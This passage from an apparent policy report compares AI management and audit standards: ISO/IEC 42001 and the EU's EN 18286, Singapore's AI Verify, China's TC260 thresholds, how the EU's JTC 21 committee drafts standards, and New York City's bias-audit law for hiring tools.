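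The second difference is the system's purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives for AI responsibly, and those objectives may go well beyond the law or barely meet its requirements. A management system under Article 17 is meant to ensure that the provider complies with the Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act differ less over risk than their definitions suggest. The standard requires an assessment of the consequences for individuals and society, so a company that looked only at its own profits would not be following it properly. The Act leaves the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, at least until an authority disagrees. But a company could meet ISO/IEC 42001 in full without meeting Article 17 of the Act, which also imposes specific duties, such as having procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

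The Commission's finding means that a provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't expect an authority to presume, on that basis, that it complies with Article 17. The finding does not imply that the standard is bad or that the certificate is worthless.

### How EN 18286 differs, clause by clause

The replacement is EN 18286:2026, which the Commission cited in the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The draft that CEN-CENELEC circulated for comment in October 2025 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The final text is not identical to it, but the draft is detailed enough to show where the two standards differ.

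| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | October 2025 draft of EN 18286 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the system covers | An organisation's management of AI | A defined set of AI systems and the provider's processes for them |
| What counts as success | Meeting the organisation's AI objectives | Meeting regulatory requirements, which is how the draft defines "quality" |
| Strategy for complying with the law | No matching clause | Clause 4.4 |
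| Leadership, planning and support | Clauses 5 to 7 | Clauses 5 to 7, some of them adapted from ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Design, testing and data | Clause 8, plus controls that the organisation selects | Clause 8, as requirements |
| Monitoring after release, suppliers and serious incidents | No matching clause | Clause 9 |
| Review and improvement | Clauses 9 and 10 | Clause 10 |

The annex mostly matches headings, so it is a rough guide. It understates the overlap in at least one place. It lists no counterpart for Clause 9 as a whole, but the draft's clause on correcting failures to meet requirements comes largely from ISO/IEC 42001.

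Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) reach a similar view in *EN 18286*, a set of slides from the British standards and certification company BSI. They rate the standard's overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 as high for management responsibility, planning, support and review. In their view, EN 18286 mainly adds evidence about each AI system, from design requirements and testing to monitoring after release. They summarise the difference by saying that ISO/IEC 42001 gives assurance about the organisation, while EN 18286 gives assurance about the regulatory conformity of particular systems.

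BSI sells certification and training for these standards, so it has a financial interest in the advice it gives. On one slide, it tells customers that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party conformity assessment. This is wrong for most of the uses on the Act's list, including CV-sorting software, whose providers do the assessment themselves.

The draft also separates two kinds of risk. Clause 6.1 covers risks to how the management system works, such as a shortage of qualified staff, and Clause 8.1 covers the harm an AI system might do. A note warns providers not to confuse them. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company could more easily put a gap in its paperwork and a danger to the public on the same list of risks.

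Draft EN 18286 is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 on some points but weaker on the reporting of concerns. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control under which an organisation "shall" set up a process for reporting concerns about its role with an AI system, and an organisation that leaves out the control must give a reason. The European draft has almost the same sentence, but with "can" in place of "shall", and recommends that any such process protect people from reprisals. A provider could follow the draft without giving its engineers a way to report concerns, and would not have to explain why.

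The draft's guidance on consulting the people affected is similarly non-binding. An annex on consulting them about fundamental rights contains sensible advice, such as starting before design work begins and paying particular attention to disadvantaged groups. But the annex is only informative and mainly uses "should", so an auditor could not fail a provider merely for ignoring it.

The draft defines quality as compliance with the rules that apply to a system, so a provider with hardly any rules to follow has very little quality to manage. Naderi and colleagues judge that if a provider of AI that is not high-risk used the standard anyway, about 47 percent of the clauses would work as they stand and another 37 percent would work with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16 percent or so, the regulatory core, would have nothing to apply to. They warn that unless the provider clearly declares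 which rules it has chosen to follow, the certified quality "collapses toward an empty statement".

### Which articles the presumption of conformity covers

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that each cited standard comes with an annex mapping the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. The presumption covers only the requirements mapped there. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 maps them as follows.

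| Provision of the AI Act | Subject | Covered in the draft? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 17(1) | The quality management system and its 13 listed elements | Yes, but the element on risk management only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(2) | Proportionality to the provider's size | No |
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Drawing up technical documentation before release and keeping it up to date | Yes |
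| Article 72 | Monitoring after the system goes on the market | Yes |
| Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15 | Risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No, other standards are meant to cover these |

The last row lists most of what people care about in an AI system, and EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity for any of it.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as one of the first building blocks, which is more accurate than its claim that the standard "changes everything". It also says the standard matters especially for Article 17.

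Until the other blocks exist, much depends on Clause 4.4 of the draft. It lets a provider show compliance with each essential requirement through cited harmonised standards, common specifications from the Commission, other standards, or its own technical solutions. A provider that uses either of the last two must document and justify its measures and supply objective evidence that they meet the requirement. A company with CV-sorting software would currently have to use one of those two for human oversight. Because it also carries out its own conformity assessment, it would be the first to judge whether its evidence was good enough, though an authority could later overrule it.

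The draft does require documentation to be written for auditors and available to notified bodies and authorities. It also requires a named role to be responsible for approving measures against risk. An official who suspects that the software is unfair could therefore at least find out who approved it and on what grounds, which is more than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would provide.

### Singapore's tests and China's pass rates

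Singapore and China have each gone further than a management-system standard, in quite different ways.

Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022 and made the software open source in 2023. The framework is based on 11 principles, including transparency, fairness, safety and human oversight. For each principle, a company answers questions about its processes and cites documents as evidence. For fairness, explainability and robustness, the company also runs technical tests on the model. The toolkit then compiles the results into a report.

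AI Verify does not set a pass mark. The toolkit helps the company choose a fairness metric, but the company makes the final choice. The hypothetical hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.61 could therefore complete the whole process with a report on its equal error rates. This is close to the "ethical disclosure by default" that Laux and colleagues proposed, but weaker, because the company picks which metric the reader sees.

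Only three of the 11 principles had technical tests, and the rest depended on process checks. A company can measure how often a model's predictions change when somebody blurs an image, but there is no obvious way to measure accountability with software. The first version of the toolkit also worked only with fairly conventional models, such as classifiers for tables and images. In 2024, the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the toolkit, released a separate tool for testing large language models.

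China took the opposite approach and set numbers. In February 2024 its national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued a technical document called TC260-003 on the security of generative AI services. It became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but providers had already been using the 2024 document to prepare the security assessments that regulators expect before a service opens to the public. The thresholds in the 2024 document include these:

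| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, inspected by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions designed to bring out risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

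The last two rows belong together because a model that refused every question would do perfectly on the third test and fail the fourth. This pairing is good design, and drafters elsewhere could use it for any requirement that a company might otherwise satisfy by making its product useless.

A numerical threshold is less exact than it looks, because it is applied to a sample. Suppose a model's true rate of acceptable answers is 89 percent, just below the 90 percent threshold. If an assessor draws 1,000 questions at random, the measured rate will have a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so the model will pass about one time in six. A model with a true rate of 91 percent will fail about one time in eight. Larger samples would reduce these errors, but they would not help if the questions were too easy, and the provider builds the question bank itself.

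What the numbers measure matters more than how exact they are. The 2024 document lists 31 security risks. Many governments would recognise some of them, such as the nine on discrimination and those on privacy and trade secrets. Eight others cover violations of "core socialist values", including content that incites people to subvert state power. A Chinese service could score better by refusing to discuss political questions that a European reader would expect it to answer. The standard is far more precise than AI Verify or ISO/IEC 42001 and easier for an assessor to check, but someone who shares none of the government's aims has little reason to treat a pass as evidence of safety. A 90 percent pass rate also allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude remarks but is clearly too many for instructions on making a weapon.

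### What the tools and trust marks cover

These schemes are a small part of what organisations have produced. The OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI includes software libraries, checklists and training courses. It also lists trust marks, which are labels or certificates that a company can display if it meets a scheme's criteria. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the whole catalogue as it stood on 17 July 2025, when 24 of its 938 entries were trust or quality marks.

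Transparency was the tools' most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools dealt with explainability or digital security, and very few with environmental sustainability. Educational tools were also less common than technical or procedural ones. Papademas and colleagues suggest that developers build tools for what is easiest to measure or most in demand, and that organisations find it easier to release information about a system than to make its decisions understandable.

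This fits the worry that checkable requirements crowd out the rest, but the counts support it only weakly. One excellent security tool may be worth more than 50 mediocre bias checklists. Companies may also get security tools from the ordinary cybersecurity market, which the OECD has no reason to search. And the distinction between transparency and explainability depends on the catalogue's labels, which Papademas and colleagues used without recoding the entries.

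The trust marks focused on testing and running a system, and fewer covered planning, design or data collection. Papademas and colleagues see this as an audit culture, and recommend that schemes add requirements for the design stage, such as assessing likely harms before building a model. They have a point, since a company that discovers biased data just before release will be tempted to ship anyway. Still, it isn't surprising that labels for finished products focus on the later stages, and the remedy may be better design standards rather than more labels.

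Most of the marks were aimed at data scientists, developers and business leaders, and much less often at policymakers and the public sector. Papademas and colleagues infer from this that companies use the marks to police themselves, but the data don't establish this. A scheme written for developers may still rely on a strict outside assessor, just as a building code written for builders relies on an inspector. Testing the inference would require checking who awards each mark, how many applicants fail, and whether any holder has ever lost one.

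Those questions are about conduct, and reading the texts can't answer them. The OECD's catalogue counts each of its 938 entries once, whether thousands of companies use the tool or nobody has opened it since its release. Similarly, a provider's documents can name the person responsible for approving measures against risk, as the draft of EN 18286 requires, whether that person studied the test results or signed without reading them.

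## How Europe's AI standards are written: evidence from the committee

JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act's standards, meets in private, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, complained that the European Commission had not done enough to make the committee open and balanced. The Ombudsman sent the Commission 13 questions. In February 2026 the Commission replied with a long account of how the committee works, who takes part and what officials had thought of its early drafts. The account is detailed on procedure, but the Commission was defending itself, and some of its evidence is on a website the public can't access.

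### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The process starts when the Commission sends a request to a recognised standards organisation. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, which accepted. They must report every six months on their progress and on how they have helped small businesses and groups such as consumer organisations to take part.

JTC 21 then drafts the standards in working groups, one of which writes those on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. National standards bodies appoint the experts, who may come from AI companies, universities, consultancies or charities. Seven Commission officials observe the committee, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write the text. The Commission believes it can insist that a standard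 match the law but has no further power over the technical content. So an official could warn the drafters that a clause on human oversight was too vague to satisfy Article 14, but could not write a better one.

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. The national bodies collect comments from anyone interested, as DIN did with the draft on human oversight in August 2026. The committee normally revises the draft in response, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote on it. The public cannot see the minutes of the meetings that produced the draft.

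The finished standard goes to the Commission, which compares it with the law and the original request. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. The European Parliament or a member state can still object formally. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What officials found in the drafts in February 2025

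Commission officials did not wait for finished standards before checking them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials, from the Commission's digital department and its Joint Research Centre, reviewed every draft that JTC 21 had under way. For other product laws the Commission has often hired outside consultants to do this. For AI it used its own staff but kept the consultants' checklist, which the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed between them. The European Commission describes these criteria from it:

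- the requirements are consistent with EU law;
- the standard does not interpret the law's requirements or repeat them unsuitably;
- the wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices;
- the tests are appropriate and reproducible, so that people can verify compliance objectively;
- the requirements concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources.

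These criteria make sense for products such as toys and toasters, but they are harder to apply to the AI Act. Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit a system's risks and context. If drafters write only "appropriate measures", they leave plenty of room for arbitrary choices. Requiring that an overseer be able to reverse a decision within ten seconds removes that room, but it comes close to interpreting what the law means by effective oversight. The last criterion fits poorly with the quality management standard, EN 18286, which is largely about how a company organises itself, but the drafters had little choice because Article 17 of the Act covers the same subject.

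The criterion on tests is stricter about reproducibility than about validity. A reviewer who doubted that the impact ratio was a good measure of fairness could object that the test was not "appropriate", but that objection is easier to dispute than a mismatch between two auditors' results.

The reviewers found faults in the level of detail ("granularity") of the technical requirements, in how the standards fitted together, and in their structure and scope. The Commission has not said which drafts had which faults, or whether the requirements were too general or too detailed. It seems more likely that they were too general, since the Joint Research Centre had called a few months earlier for requirements with verifiable outcomes. Poor fit between standards could matter just as much. The draft of EN 18286, for instance, leaves much of risk management to a separate standard. If the drafters of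 each standard assume that the other one covers a requirement, neither standard will include it.

The review is good evidence that a specification gap existed in early 2025, because the people who found it had read all the drafts and knew the law well. It is much weaker evidence about the drafts as they stand now, because its purpose was to get the experts to fix them.

### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

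The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was published, so the experts began work from a proposal that legislators were still changing. When the final text appeared in July 2024, the experts had about nine months left until the deadline.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
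| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request, with a new deadline of August 2025 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, and the draft of EN 18286 goes out for comment |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish EN 18286; the EU postpones the high-risk duties |
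| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses on the Act's own list |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The deadlines in the table come from European Parliament Research. The revised deadline gave JTC 21 only about two months, so probably few people expected the committee to meet it.

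In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. The boards also allowed the committee to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. In that case, the committee would deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, and would start work on that version immediately after publication.

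This last measure makes the enquiry a weaker safeguard. Suppose a disability organisation points out that the draft on human oversight assumes every overseer can see a screen. Even if the whole committee agrees, the first version may keep the mistake, and providers could rely on that version once the Commission cited it. National bodies can still reject a bad draft at the enquiry stage, and the Commission can refuse to cite it, but either step would hold up the whole standard over what may be one bad clause.

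CEN and CENELEC addressed such worries in advance. They had consulted the consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations that receive EU funding to take part, and they promised the measures would be temporary. There is also a case for hurrying, because a standard with known mistakes might well protect job applicants better than letting providers choose their own methods for human oversight.

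EN 18286 was the first of the standards to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to cite it, Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was almost a year and a half after the original deadline for the whole set.

By then the EU had postponed the Act's high-risk duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first duties were due to start. In the regulation's second recital, the European Parliament and Council blamed the late standards for making compliance more burdensome than expected. They also blamed member states' delays in setting up the authorities and conformity assessment arrangements that the Act requires. The postponement therefore can't be attributed to JTC 21 alone. Legislators might have postponed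 the duties even if the standards had been on time, if there were still no authorities to enforce the duties.

The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around and remove any temptation for a company's experts to slow down a draft to gain time. With fixed dates, however, the duties could begin before the standards are ready.

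The postponement delays protections for people outside the committee. If CV-sorting software unfairly rejects someone in early 2027, that person can still use discrimination and data protection law, but the provider will not yet have to meet the Act's duties, such as testing data for bias and designing for human oversight.

The other standards in the Commission's request were still in development in October 2026. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to citation. If the standard on human oversight takes as long, the Commission will cite it in about August 2027, four months before the first duties begin. That would leave little time to redesign a product, although companies can start from the draft. The emergency measures might shorten the wait, but critical comments in the enquiry or a refusal to cite the standard would lengthen it.

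The Commission can instead write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act, which also give providers a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime it was considering guidance, which would be quicker to produce but would not give the presumption. Work on standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, has not begun. European Parliament Research found that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It was instead directing companies to a code of practice, which does not give the presumption either.

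### Two counts of who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission disagree about who writes the standards. The group sent the Commission its figures in a list of questions, and later published the questions with the Commission's answers (European Commission, 2025). It had identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16 percent (about 23 people) were academics, and 9 percent (about 13 people) came from civil society.

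A year later, by contrast, the Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Committee questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who ran it | A campaign group outside the committee | JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness |
| Date | By January 2025 | Launched in March 2025 |
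| Who is in it | 143 participants whom the group identified | Experts in the working groups who answered |
| Who decided which interest a person represents | The group's researchers | The experts, in their answers |
| Main result | Companies and consultancies: more than half | Civil society, authorities, academics and independents: more than half |
| Where the results are | Headline shares are public | On a platform that requires a login |

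The two majorities contradict each other only if they describe the same people in the same categories, and they may well not. Suppose that 79 of the 143 participants came from companies or consultancies and 64 from elsewhere. If eight of the 79 were self-employed consultants who ticked "independent", that difference in classification alone would reverse the majority, leaving 71 from companies or consultancies and 72 from elsewhere.

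Uneven response rates could have the same effect. Suppose 40 percent of the corporate experts among the same 143 people returned the questionnaire, and 60 percent of the others did. There would be about 32 corporate answers and 38 from the others, who would then have a 54 percent majority. The Commission gave no response rate, so nobody outside the committee can check whether something like this happened.

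Each count may be biased. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against business influence, so it had a reason to count consultants with companies. It also had to work out people's affiliations from outside, because there is no official list. The Commission had a reason to present the questionnaire results favourably, and adding four categories together could do that. But the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group that ran the questionnaire, and trade unions have no obvious motive for making industry look weaker than it is.

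The campaign group's figures are more useful for finding out how many experts speak for job applicants or patients, because they report civil society's share separately. A total that also includes civil servants, professors and freelancers is of very little use for this.

It may also be a mistake to read much into either majority. National bodies cast the formal vote, not individual experts, and drafting depends a good deal on who has time to write text and attend meetings. A headcount gives equal weight to a volunteer who joins one call and an expert whose employer pays for several days of standards work a month, even though the funded expert can do far more.

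### Whether civil society has influence as well as seats

Civil society groups hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group that drafted EN 18286. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, now with a co-chair from the consumer organisation ANEC, which also has experts in every working group. According to an item on the CEN-CENELEC website, ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The environmental organisation ECOS is less active and, as far as the Commission can tell, mostly monitors the work.

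The EU contributes an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC for their work on all standards, not just AI. It has also given Small Business Standards €1.65 million. The European Commission acknowledges that these organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part, the way standards bodies are run and a shortage of people who understand standardisation.

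In *For a standardisation governance act*, ANEC and BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) made the case for deeper reform.

BEUC is an umbrella group for European consumer organisations. The two wanted a system in which legislators delegate no lawmaking to standards bodies, and in which groups like theirs "are not only present but can have an impact".

The test of impact is what ended up in the text. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a process for reporting concerns was optional, and the annex on consulting affected people contained no binding requirements. Consumer experts had been involved from the start, but that was evidently not enough to make those provisions binding at that stage. This doesn't prove that companies blocked them. Small firms may dislike extra duties as much as large ones do, and the drafters may have thought that the Act did not require more. The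 minutes might show who proposed the optional wording and who objected, but they are confidential.

The Commission defends industry's large role by saying that the work is highly technical and that companies are the main users of the standards. The first reason is strong, because a test can't protect anyone if engineers can't run it. The second is less convincing, because the standards are also meant to restrain the companies that use them.

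### What the courts have decided

The dispute over the committee's openness depends partly on whether harmonised standards are law. In the 2016 case *James Elliott Construction*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such standards form part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. The court also expected the Commission to subject those organisations' work to "detailed monitoring".

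The second case, *Public.Resource.Org*, was about access to standards. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell copies. In 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission because people have an overriding interest in reading standards that are part of the law.

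Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to extend this reasoning to the drafting process. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and its working documents, to make consultants name their clients, and to improve the balance of interests. It based these proposals on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission first answered, in January 2025, that it "is not responsible" for the content of the standards or how the organisations produce them. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry in September 2025, described this as hard to reconcile with recent case law. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, also pointed out that the AI standards would involve broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

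The European Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete because it omitted the Commission's mention of its power to review standards and refuse to endorse them. The Commission now fully accepted a duty to monitor the drafting in detail. It also listed changes it had made since the 2016 judgment, such as citing standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation.

The Commission conceded little on openness. A standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so in the Commission's view a draft is not yet part of EU law and the 2024 judgment does not apply. Minutes and experts' contributions never become law. Publishing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, so the Commission would have to refuse requests for them unless there was an overriding public interest.

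This reading of the judgment is plausible, but it does not answer the objection about accountability. People gain the right to read a standard only after the committee has made the choices in it. The public enquiry helps, because people can comment on a draft before then, but they cannot find out which alternatives the experts rejected or which experts' employers stood to gain.

The commercial argument also applies better to some documents than to others. A late draft resembles the product that national bodies sell, so publishing it could plausibly reduce their sales. Publishing a list of experts and their employers seems much less likely to do so, but there are other reasons to keep such a list private. The Commission has cited data protection, and the committee's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information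 from outside the official minutes. An engineer may be more willing to admit that her company's product would fail a proposed test if nobody can attribute the admission to her.

The Commission appears to know little about the experts' affiliations. CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so Commission officials who log in cannot see whether a consultant has a large AI developer as a client.

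The Commission rejected the expert-group rules because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but it doesn't justify rejecting disclosure, since requiring consultants to name their clients would not exclude anybody.

### The Ombudsman's decision

By spring 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, was largely satisfied with the explanation of how the Commission monitors the committee, but not with that of the committee's secrecy. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether there might also be an overriding public interest in disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal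 means the Commission had to demand more openness and how it would handle requests for such documents.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviewed standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she also encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office's announcement two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with the request for more transparency.

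The decision counts in the Commission's favour, particularly because the Ombudsman's staff had inspected documents that the public has not seen. But the inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, and a finding that officials supervised the committee properly does not show which count of its members is right or whether the standards will protect people well. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit, and she cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions.

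The public has a right to read EN 18286 but no established right to know who wrote it. A court could establish that right. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes, and was told in August that the department responsible did not hold them. It did not ask the Commission to reconsider, which applicants normally have to do before they can sue.

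## Mandatory bias audits in New York City: evidence from the field

The EU's rules for hiring software will not apply until December 2027, but New York City has enforced a narrower law since July 2023, long enough for researchers to see how employers, auditors and officials behave under it. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

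### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend candidates, provided that the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its final rule. A tool counts only if the employer does at least one of these things:

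- relies on the tool's output and nothing else;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including people's decisions.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review concluded that New York City's law probably covers a tool only if its output is the only factor in the decision or the most significant one. Suppose two employers buy the same CV-sorting software. When choosing whom to interview, one gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight, and gives experience and a writing test 30 percent each. The other gives the score 30 percent and the other two criteria 35 percent each. Only the first employer needs an audit, though the second employer's applicants may lose interviews to the same bias. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

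The definition was disputed from the start. Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) studied the law using public comments on the draft rules and interviews with auditors. According to the summary in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had shaped both the definition and the law's lack of attention to age, disability and pregnancy.

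The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. An employer therefore needs no audit to use software that searches a database of CVs and decides whom to invite to apply, although such a search can exclude people before they have a chance to apply.

### What the auditor calculates and the employer publishes

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

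The employer must then post on the employment section of its website the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before it uses the tool. The notice has to explain how to ask for an alternative process, if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either, but needs no accreditation or official approval. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool for a year could therefore cost about $547,000, plus penalties for missing notices.

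The law has no pass mark. The department's FAQ confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. One of the worked examples in the City of New York's own rule concerns a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men, for an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and carry on using the tool without breaking this law. (The example has only 12 Asian women in it, so three more of them above the median would have doubled the ratio, and small groups in real audits are just as sensitive to chance.)

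Other laws do ban discrimination, and the department refers complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights. So one agency checks whether an employer has published its numbers, and another has to act if those numbers suggest discrimination. The specification gap is wide because the principle is that hiring should not discriminate, while the audit law only requires that someone calculate ratios and that the employer publish them.

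### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

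| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, only some of which are violations, so the table doesn't show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it is hiding, it may send its notices by email, or it may have posted everything on a part of its website where the students didn't look. Nobody outside the company can tell which reason applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

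Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers could not check this. Two others supplied audit reports that the researchers had missed in their search. One company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

This verification gap exists before anyone examines a tool. Researchers can count the employers that published an audit, but they can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers had to publish one. The employers the students checked were also mostly ones that hire graduates, and hiring for warehouses or restaurants may be different.

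Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found audits for roughly ten companies, or about 2 percent, of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98 percent of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. The 98 percent figure may include software the law doesn't cover, such as programs that only store applications and send reminders. Still, it would be surprising if only about ten of these companies used a covered tool to hire in New York City.

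### What the published audits measured

Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of tools from 22 vendors. There is no public register, and employers often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Of the 25 reports from 2023, the team found a 2024 successor for only 13. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, which would be lawful, and some may have let the audit lapse.

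About 75 percent of the reports used historical data, which are records of how the tool treated real applicants. Vendors may pool these records from many employers, and an employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose an employer supplies 200 of the 20,000 applicants in a pool and sets an unusually high cut-off that excludes nearly all its Black applicants. Its figures would hardly change the pooled ratio, so it could post a reassuring audit based almost entirely on other companies' applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. They also found that several employers' reports on the same vendor's tools contained many identical results.

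Another 16 percent used test data, which the rule allows when there is too little historical data, and the remaining 9 percent did not make clear which data they used. The department's only requirement for test data was an explanation of its source. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their results were not evidence about the tool being audited. Others used data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

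The scoring rate has a different weakness, in that it can miss disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate. The audit would not reveal this disparity because it uses the median as its cutoff, and hardly any employer with 200 applicants interviews 100 of them. This poor construct validity comes more from the law than from the auditors, since the rule prescribes the median. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, which would reveal the disparity in this example.

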